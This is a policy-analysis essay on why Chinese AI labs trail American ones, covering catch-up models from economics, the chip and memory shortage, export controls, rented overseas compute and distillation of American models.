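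scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back other models in the summer of 2026, because it was unclear whether the law would let them release systems with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after K3, so it may well have had a version in July. But such dates are uncertain, and even Anthropic's February date may refer to a different version from the one it later released.

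Chinese companies may hold models back too. The public record doesn't show whether their run of "Flash" releases between July and October means they had no stronger models, were still testing stronger ones, or lacked the chips to serve them.

If both sides' delays were public, correcting for them would be simple:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

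If the leader waits three months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, a public lag of four months means an actual lag of six. If both wait three months, the public lag equals the actual lag. Adding Anthropic's delay while assuming that Moonshot has none therefore gives an upper bound rather than the most likely estimate.

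## Why a follower can stay a fixed distance behind

Since 2023, chip rules, budgets and models have all changed, yet China's lag has kept returning to roughly the same length. A follower learns from the leader, and it has more to learn the further behind it is. It therefore speeds up when it falls back and slows down when it gets close, until both advance at the same rate. This can produce a steady lag without a coincidence or a permanent handicap.

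### Catch-up in economics

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) puts this idea into equations. Nelson and Phelps focused on education because better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. In the simpler version of their model, a country uses the techniques that were the best available a fixed number of years ago, and education shortens the delay. The country then grows as fast as the frontier and stays the same number of years behind. Nelson and Phelps found this version unsatisfactory because the delay doesn't depend on how much the unused techniques are worth.

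In the other version, the follower's progress is proportional to the gap. A follower that is far behind grows faster than the frontier, so the gap narrows, which slows the follower until the two growth rates match. If the frontier stopped moving, the follower would catch up completely. Otherwise a gap remains, and it is larger when the frontier moves faster.

Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that latecomers borrow advanced technology and find substitutes for what they lack, rather than simply repeating the leader's path. Fishlow (2003), reviewing the book, gives the examples of Germany, where large banks supplied the capital for industry, and Russia, which was further behind and relied on the state. On this view, a missing institution holds a country back only if nothing can replace it. DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund instead of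 outside investors, is a small example. But Fishlow notes that the theory does little to explain the many countries that failed to develop.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, thought that catching up required "social capability", which includes education, well-run companies, working financial markets and openness to new firms. Among 16 industrialised countries, those with the lowest productivity in 1870 tended to have the fastest productivity growth over the next 109 years (rank correlation −0.97). The sample exaggerates this pattern because it includes only countries that had become rich. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew quite what social capability meant or how to measure it, which is also a problem for anyone who blames China's lag on its institutions.

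### How knowledge reaches a follower

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways knowledge spreads between AI developers. Researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. They also benefit from knowing that something can be done, because laboratories are willing to put much more effort into a problem once another laboratory has solved it.

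A follower may need very little information. A small academic team got fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only half the training compute. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own within months, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had needed only about two weeks.

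Distillation is a further route, which carries a model's abilities rather than the ideas behind it.

Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood every innovation on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model that used it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so borrowed knowledge hasn't replaced their own research. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and hire researchers from smaller laboratories, which reduces the follower's net benefit from copying.

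An account from inside the Chinese industry describes a lag similar to Nelson and Phelps' fixed delay. People at AI laboratories told the newsletter AI Proem that a leading American company might pay $10 million for expert-labelled training data and get one or two months of exclusive use (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*). Chinese companies could then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million and run their own post-training, often on a base model that DeepSeek had published. On this account, "months behind" means the time it takes to get access to the data and complete a round of training.

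These are anecdotes that AI Proem didn't verify. It also cautions that Moonshot and Z.ai have done a lot of engineering that bought data can't explain. One of its readers reasonably asked why Kimi and GLM score higher than DeepSeek's own models if Chinese laboratories just wait for DeepSeek.

### A simple illustration

The algebra below shows how a follower's own research and the spillovers it receives combine to produce a lag. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for China.

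Suppose the leader gains g points of capability per month. The follower gains r points from its own research, plus a fraction s of the gap between them:

follower's monthly gain = r + s × gap

The gap stops changing when both sides gain the same amount, which means g = r + s × gap. Solving for the gap and dividing by the leader's speed gives the lag:

gap = (g − r) / s

lag in months = gap / g = (1 − r/g) / s

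If the follower's own research is 60% as fast as the leader's progress (r = 0.6g) and spillovers close a fifteenth of the gap each month (s = 1/15), the lag settles at 0.4 × 15 = 6 months without anyone aiming for it. If a burst of American releases widens the gap, spillovers increase and the follower temporarily advances faster than the leader. Half of any such disturbance disappears in about ten months, so the lag can vary considerably around a stable average.

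Halving s doubles the lag to 12 months, while raising r to 0.8g cuts it to three. Spillovers can bring a follower close to the leader, but they shrink as the gap closes, so the follower can overtake only if r is greater than g.

The same six months can also come from very different combinations of research and spillovers.

| Follower | Own research (r) | Share of gap closed each month (s) | Lag now | Lag one year after all spillovers stop | Eventual lag if the leader's speed doubles and r stays the same |
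|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong research, weak spillovers | 0.8g | 1/30 | 6 months | 8.4 months | 18 months |
| Moderate research and spillovers | 0.6g | 1/15 | 6 months | 10.8 months | 10.5 months |
| Weak research, strong spillovers | 0.2g | 2/15 | 6 months | 15.6 months | 6.8 months |

Neither the lag nor growth rates distinguish these three followers. By scaling01's estimate, Moonshot's models have gained 13.8 ECI points a year and OpenAI's 14.3. Those rates are consistent with a follower keeping pace, but Moonshot's figure includes whatever it learned from others.

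Even a reliable estimate of r wouldn't show whether the lag is structural, because export controls, weak demand and cautious managers would all reduce a company's own research, and these equations don't distinguish between them. Epoch AI guesses that China's lag has changed little because the difference in compute has changed little, which would keep r/g constant.

Spillovers could keep the lag steady even if each generation of models is harder to match, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. Gwern's essay does not include this explanation.

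Spillovers may help a follower less when it is too far behind to use what the leader knows. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) extended Nelson and Phelps' equations and tested them on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and a version with this limit fit the data better. The paper identified 27 countries whose education levels in 1960 were too low for them to keep up, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States.

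For an AI company, too small a cluster could be the equivalent of too little schooling. Epoch AI notes that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is one of them. A company without enough chips could fully understand such a method and still gain little from it. A steady lag could then start to grow, as Gwern predicted for training runs on a million chips.

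### What a constant number of months hides

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. scaling01 estimates that AI's "time horizon" in software engineering doubles about every four months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as those the follower can handle. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

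The lag in months is also slow to reflect a change in the leader's speed. Suppose the leader in the six-month example doubles its pace while the follower's own research stays the same. The gap in points widens immediately, but the lag first falls to about five months, because the follower is still passing levels the leader reached before it sped up and the wider gap gives it more to copy. The lag takes almost eight months to return to six. After a year it is about seven and still rising toward 10.5.

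By then the gap in points will be three and a half times its starting size. So when the American lead grows on a benchmark index but not in months, as it did in late 2026, the lead in months may just take longer to grow.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The leader's speed could increase if AI does more of the research. If the leading company's models help it build better ones, and the follower has no comparable help, g rises and r does not.

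The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

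METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. It also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

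Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

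In the six-month example, a 1.7-fold increase in g with no change in r would eventually raise the lag to 9.7 months. A 1.4-fold increase would eventually raise it to 8.6 months, but only to about 6.6 months after the first year. Published estimates of China's lag vary by far more than that 0.6-month rise, so a steady lag in December 2026 is poor evidence that AI-assisted research isn't helping the leaders pull away.

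But followers can use AI in their research too. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. Chinese developers can also pay for American models or get around the restrictions on them. If AI doubled both the leader's progress and the follower's own research speed, the lag in the example would return to six months, although the gap in points would still be twice as large as before. If it raised the follower's research speed by only 50%, the lag would settle at a little over eight months.

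A follower with similar AI tools may still not speed up its research as much as the leader. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to gain more, because they can run more copies of the best models on their research. It thinks this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. The leader also uses each new model before anyone else. If research speeds up only once, the follower can get the same help some months later, but if it keeps speeding up, the follower will always be working with weaker assistants. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

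Stronger spillovers could offset the leader's advantage. In the example, they would have to become 75% stronger to keep the lag at six months after the leader's speed doubled. Theft is one way spillovers could become stronger. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights.

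American companies are trying to reduce spillovers. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies can also keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they then lose the revenue from selling those models widely.

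## Whether scarce chips explain the gap

If American companies share less of what they know, Chinese developers will depend more on their own research, which requires chips. China has far fewer chips than the United States, and the shortage alone would suggest a much longer lag than the four to eight months in most recent estimates.

### The size of the shortage

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That is about seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes the chips China makes itself.

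Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's compute. ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, whereas Epoch AI's customs records show where the chips are. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates a share of about 11%, but it measures electricity instead of processing power, which gives more weight to inefficient chips.

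National totals also don't show how much compute any one developer has. Five American cloud companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the top AI laboratories don't use a lot of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Moonshot's disadvantage against either could therefore be larger or smaller than seven to one.

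The size of the largest data centres matters too, because a big training run needs many chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track the construction of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. The August figure is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

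By August 2026 Horinger had roughly matched the American record of August 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents, so it was about two years behind. The American record has doubled every seven months since then. The comparison is rough because Horinger's chips are spread over several buildings, and Chinese companies may have larger sites elsewhere or rent larger ones abroad.

If models improved strictly in line with the size of the largest data centre, Chinese models would also trail by about two years. They don't, so either Chinese developers make up for the missing chips in other ways or data centre size matters less than people tend to assume. There is evidence for both.

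### Why China cannot make enough chips

China's chip shortage starts with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the advanced ones. Export controls keep the best of these out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

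SMIC also has to throw away more of what it prints. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's, on processes of the same generation. A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, so larger dies fail more often. If defects are spread evenly at random, then

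share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 40% of 665-square-millimetre dies work, then 58% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei made almost exactly this reduction between its Ascend 910C chip and the newer Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. But smaller dies have room for fewer circuits, and the Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100.

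Memory is currently the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, so Huawei has had to get HBM elsewhere for most of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

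| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The chips with slower memory are useful mainly for processing a user's prompt. Fast memory matters more for writing the answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again and again. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out during 2026.

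Software is the last obstacle. Nvidia has refined its programming system, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Developers complain that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Many Chinese companies use Ascend chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

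That division may be breaking down. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, the software is now good enough for large training runs, and the main problem is the number of chips.

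### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each will have roughly a seventh of an Nvidia chip's processing power. Huawei's total will therefore be less than 4% of the processing power Nvidia produces, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
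| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028 | About 1 million, using only Chinese HBM | Nearly 100 million |

The 4% figure does not compare China with the United States, because Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, and Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips in China. On the other hand, Huawei's customers probably get less performance from each chip than its specifications indicate, because the software is weak.

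More memory would help Huawei, but not enough to match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. With memory less scarce, Huawei's weaker processors would become a bigger constraint.

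China's difficulty in making chips is structural in the sense that it would persist even if the United States sold it more chips. But those sales would make the difficulty less important, because Chinese developers wouldn't need Huawei's chips to train their models.

### How the controls changed

The US government has repeatedly changed which chips it allows Nvidia to sell to China. In October 2022 it barred the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The government barred the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the government also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

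China still bought a lot of chips. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China in 2024, mostly versions with reduced performance, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market.

In April 2025 the US government required licences to export the H20, a cut-down Nvidia chip, to China, and by July it had promised to grant them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was necessary to get China to resume shipments of rare earths, according to SemiAnalysis. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and of another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the stated purpose was to promote domestic alternatives.

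So part of the shortage was Beijing's own choice. It gave up compute that Chinese developers could have used immediately in order to build an industry that might supply them later. But the ban doesn't show that Beijing would refuse better chips. IFP calculated that a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with 30–50% of its performance removed would still have 12 to 17 times the processing power of an H20.

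On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had cleared for China. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping the controls because Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. These reversals make it hard to use the record since 2022 to test whether scarce chips explain the gap, because the controls, though in force throughout, kept changing and were never complete.

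### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies prepared for the controls on memory by buying more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei also obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through shell companies, according to an estimate cited by Blablová and Rahman. Much of China's apparent progress in making chips therefore relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers.

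Smugglers also supply finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One route may run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

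These amounts are hard to reconcile with Gwern's picture of smugglers carrying a few chips in their luggage. Billions of dollars' worth of whole servers could fill a large data centre if one buyer could collect enough of them. The median estimate is eight times Horinger's capacity.

Renting is simpler, because the chips never enter China. *The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), Moonshot was looking in early November 2026 to rent Nvidia chips in Europe from neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

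The investment firm Wing had declared the offshore loophole closed months earlier. Its *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says that on 31 May the US Commerce Department extended its licensing rules to any buyer with a Chinese parent company. The rule covered chip buyers, but Hess reports that American law still did not stop cloud companies from selling computing time to Chinese customers.

### The November 2026 rule

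Washington closed much of that gap on 19 November with a new Commerce Department licensing rule, meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Some data centres that already provide such access have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Easy Mandarin News' *The U.S. Tightens Restrictions on Computing Power* (2026).

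The announcement had immediate effects. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that week that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) adds that Tencent expected a delay to its Hunyuan model and that Alibaba planned to use more chips of its own design.

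People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and that losing all its overseas computing could stretch this interval to twelve months or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). According to the same report, the rule is also partly responsible for the expected delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

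A longer interval would raise the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and that each of its models trailed by 4.4 months on release, the shortest lag scaling01 calculated for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the lag grows between releases:

average lag = lag on release + half the interval between releases

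If releases are six months apart, the average lag is 7.4 months, close to Epoch AI's figure for China since 2023. If they are twelve months apart, it is 10.4 months. In reality, other companies' releases would fill some of the gap, but the rule restricts them too.

The forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas access, which licences or evasion might prevent. Chinese companies that hope to get the rule changed also have a reason to exaggerate the harm. Still, Moonshot gave up a large contract, which is stronger evidence of dependence than a complaint would be.

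### Kimi K3 and the problem of scattered chips

Gwern argued in 2024 that China had plenty of chips, but that no owner had enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tests that argument, because the company found enough chips to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

It is less clear where Moonshot found the chips. If losing overseas computing would double the time between Moonshot's releases, the company probably did at least some of the work on K3 abroad, but that doesn't establish where the main training run took place. If Moonshot used a rented cluster in another country, Gwern could still be right that chips inside China were too scattered, but wrong to conclude that Chinese companies couldn't train large models. The November rule would then be a serious threat to K3's successors. If Moonshot trained K3 in China, Gwern's premise that chips there were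 too scattered was out of date by 2026.

K3's size says less about the chips it needed than one might think. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek's R1 activates only 5.5% of its parameters at a time. If K3 activated the same share, it would use about 154 billion parameters per token. Suppose Moonshot trained it on 50 trillion tokens. Pre-training would then take

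6 × 154 billion × 50 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 operations

A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 30% of its top speed could do this in about ten weeks. Both the active share and the number of tokens are guesses, and the calculation leaves out post-training and failed runs. But it shows how a model of K3's size could be trained on a cluster much smaller than the 100,000 chips Gwern had in mind, even if chips are too scattered for the biggest American-style runs.

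### How much compute a frontier model needs

New figures from Anthropic suggest that many American models didn't need an enormous cluster either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in capability.

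His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude took to train. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs include some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that many used considerably less than that, and that the figures include reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

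China appears able to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Horinger's chips could perform about 8 × 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. If the whole site trained one model at 30% of that speed, the run would take about 48 days. At 10%, which may be more realistic because Huawei chips are hard to coordinate across several buildings, it would take almost five months.

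Renting would also be affordable for a large startup. The Business Times quotes an hourly price of $7.19 for Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. At that price, $150 million buys about 21 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 6 × 10^25 operations at 30% of top speed. The Indonesian deal that Moonshot abandoned could therefore have covered more than half of a 10^26-operation run, and a larger share with a negotiated discount.

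Kaplan's figure applies only to "most" models, so some of Anthropic's strongest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10^26 operations, and gives 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for the first Fable 5. Horinger would need about five months for that, even at 30% of top speed. Nesov also lowered an earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. These are an outsider's estimates, but they fit the idea that an American company can train a very good model on a moderately large cluster.

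Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make that year could in theory perform 10^28 operations annually. They still thought the supply was probably insufficient for leading models, because many developers shared it, much of it went to serving users, and large Huawei clusters ran inefficiently. But 10^28 is a hundred times 10^26, so even with heavy losses, one well-supplied developer could have trained a model on the scale of most 2026 Claudes. If Chinese models do trail, a shortage of chips for the final training run is unlikely to be the only cause.

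Even if the lag comes from weaker algorithms, scarce chips could still explain it, because companies discover algorithms by running experiments, and those need chips. McCandlish himself called compute an important foundation of AI research. A company that has enough chips for one final training run but can run only a seventh as many experiments as its rival will find fewer improvements and learn later which ones work.

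Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones because some improvements help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design that activates only part of a model at a time makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that could test the design only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

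Research could easily take more compute than everything else a developer does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide up their chips. Its sample disclosure, which uses illustrative numbers, gives 64% to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. In a company with that split, a chip shortage would mostly hurt the research done before the final training run.

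Controls on the total supply of chips could therefore slow Chinese developers even if they had enough chips for any single run, but controls that only prevented huge clusters would do less than Gwern thought. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic's training runs are small is fairly credible, because the company has campaigned for tighter controls and the disclosure does little to help its case, although it does make the company's researchers look good.

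### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Some people think the controls have partly backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Hugging Face links hardware limits to the spread of Chinese open-weight models that need less compute. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies also use chips more efficiently when running models, by processing many users' requests together and by using separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers.

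Scarcity may well have made this work more urgent, but companies with plenty of chips have reason to do it too, because every saving lets them run more experiments or serve more customers. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网, although it has far more compute than Moonshot or DeepSeek. Scarcity also causes problems that efficiency doesn't solve. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still handled most of DeepSeek's traffic.

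The controls could also backfire more slowly, by strengthening Huawei. When Chinese laboratories can't get Nvidia chips, they use Huawei's and find the faults in its software. Huawei can then fix the faults and design its next chips around what the laboratories need. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest, but that the process is still at an early stage because Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can. IFP notes that American policymakers may cite this risk as a reason to sell China better chips, which would take customers away from Huawei.

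Better software is likely to have only a small effect compared with the chip shortage for several years, because it would not give SMIC better machines or CXMT more memory. With a seventh of the American supply, Chinese developers would need to get seven times as much out of each chip to make up the difference. They would also have to stop American companies from copying their methods, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs.

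## Whether Chinese labs mainly copy

Copying goes both ways, since Chinese companies also rely on decades of American research. Judging whether Chinese labs mainly copy requires separating four practices that people call copying.

- Repeating a published idea. A developer reads about a method, or just learns that it works, and builds its own version. It still has to gather the data and pay for the training.
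- Building on open weights. A developer downloads a finished model and trains it further, which saves most of the cost of pre-training.
- Training on a rival's outputs. This is distillation of a competitor's model, and it usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.
- Theft. A thief who takes a model's weights has the whole model and needn't train anything. Stolen code or design documents save less.

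Accounts of Chinese AI often don't distinguish between reusing a model's weights and reusing only its design. People in the industry told AI Proem that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek's V3 and that Z.ai built GLM-5 on V3.2, which could mean either. The published sizes suggest that they reused only the design. DeepSeek's two models have 671 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion and GLM-5 has 744 billion. Moonshot and Z.ai also reported pre-training runs of more than 15 trillion and 28 trillion tokens, which would make little sense if they had started from a finished model.

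Companies outside China build on weights too. Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 coding model started from Kimi K2.5.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, calls distillation "IP theft" as well, and McGuire endorsed that description in the interview with Froman. But people who distill a model collect only its answers, not its weights, so they still have to train their own model.

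### How distillation works

A developer sends a stronger model, called the teacher, a long list of prompts, such as programming problems. It keeps the best answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them one token at a time. For each answer, the training procedure adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher actually wrote. Pre-training uses the same calculation, but on general text instead of worked solutions to hard problems.

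Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the student doesn't have to discover the solutions itself. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts would need about that many, on average, to find one success to learn from. A teacher that succeeds half the time would supply one in about two attempts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes a former Alibaba engineer who said this saving attracts developers short of compute, since they pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly.

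In its report on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. The copy distilled from R1, by training on about 800,000 examples prepared with it, scored 73%. R1 itself scored 80%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the economical choice for small models, but that surpassing the teacher model might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

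A model trained on another model's answers learns only what those answers reveal. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley reported an early example in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had barely improved on tasks that the training answers didn't cover, because they had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding more answers.

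Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips to pre-train the base model and serve customers. Leading American companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the part of the answer most useful for distillation.

### Using a stronger model as a grader

A developer can also use the stronger model to score answers instead of writing them. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a short program can check a sum but can't judge whether a summary is clear or a large program is well organised. The stronger model can do this if the developer gives it a list of criteria. The student model then writes every answer itself and learns to prefer those the stronger model scores highly.

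Using an established model to grade a newer one counts as distillation because the newer model's developer gets judgement that it would otherwise have to buy from human experts or build into its own grader. The News International, describing a memo that OpenAI sent to Congress in February 2026, defines distillation as this use of an established model to evaluate a newer one. Grading is harder to detect afterwards than training on the established model's answers, because the newer model needn't imitate their wording. It may also let the newer model overtake the established one on some tasks, because recognising a good proof is often easier than writing one.

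Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks with lists of criteria. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai and Xiaomi later had Claude judge answers too.

### The American accusations

In its memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees had written code to access the models. Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

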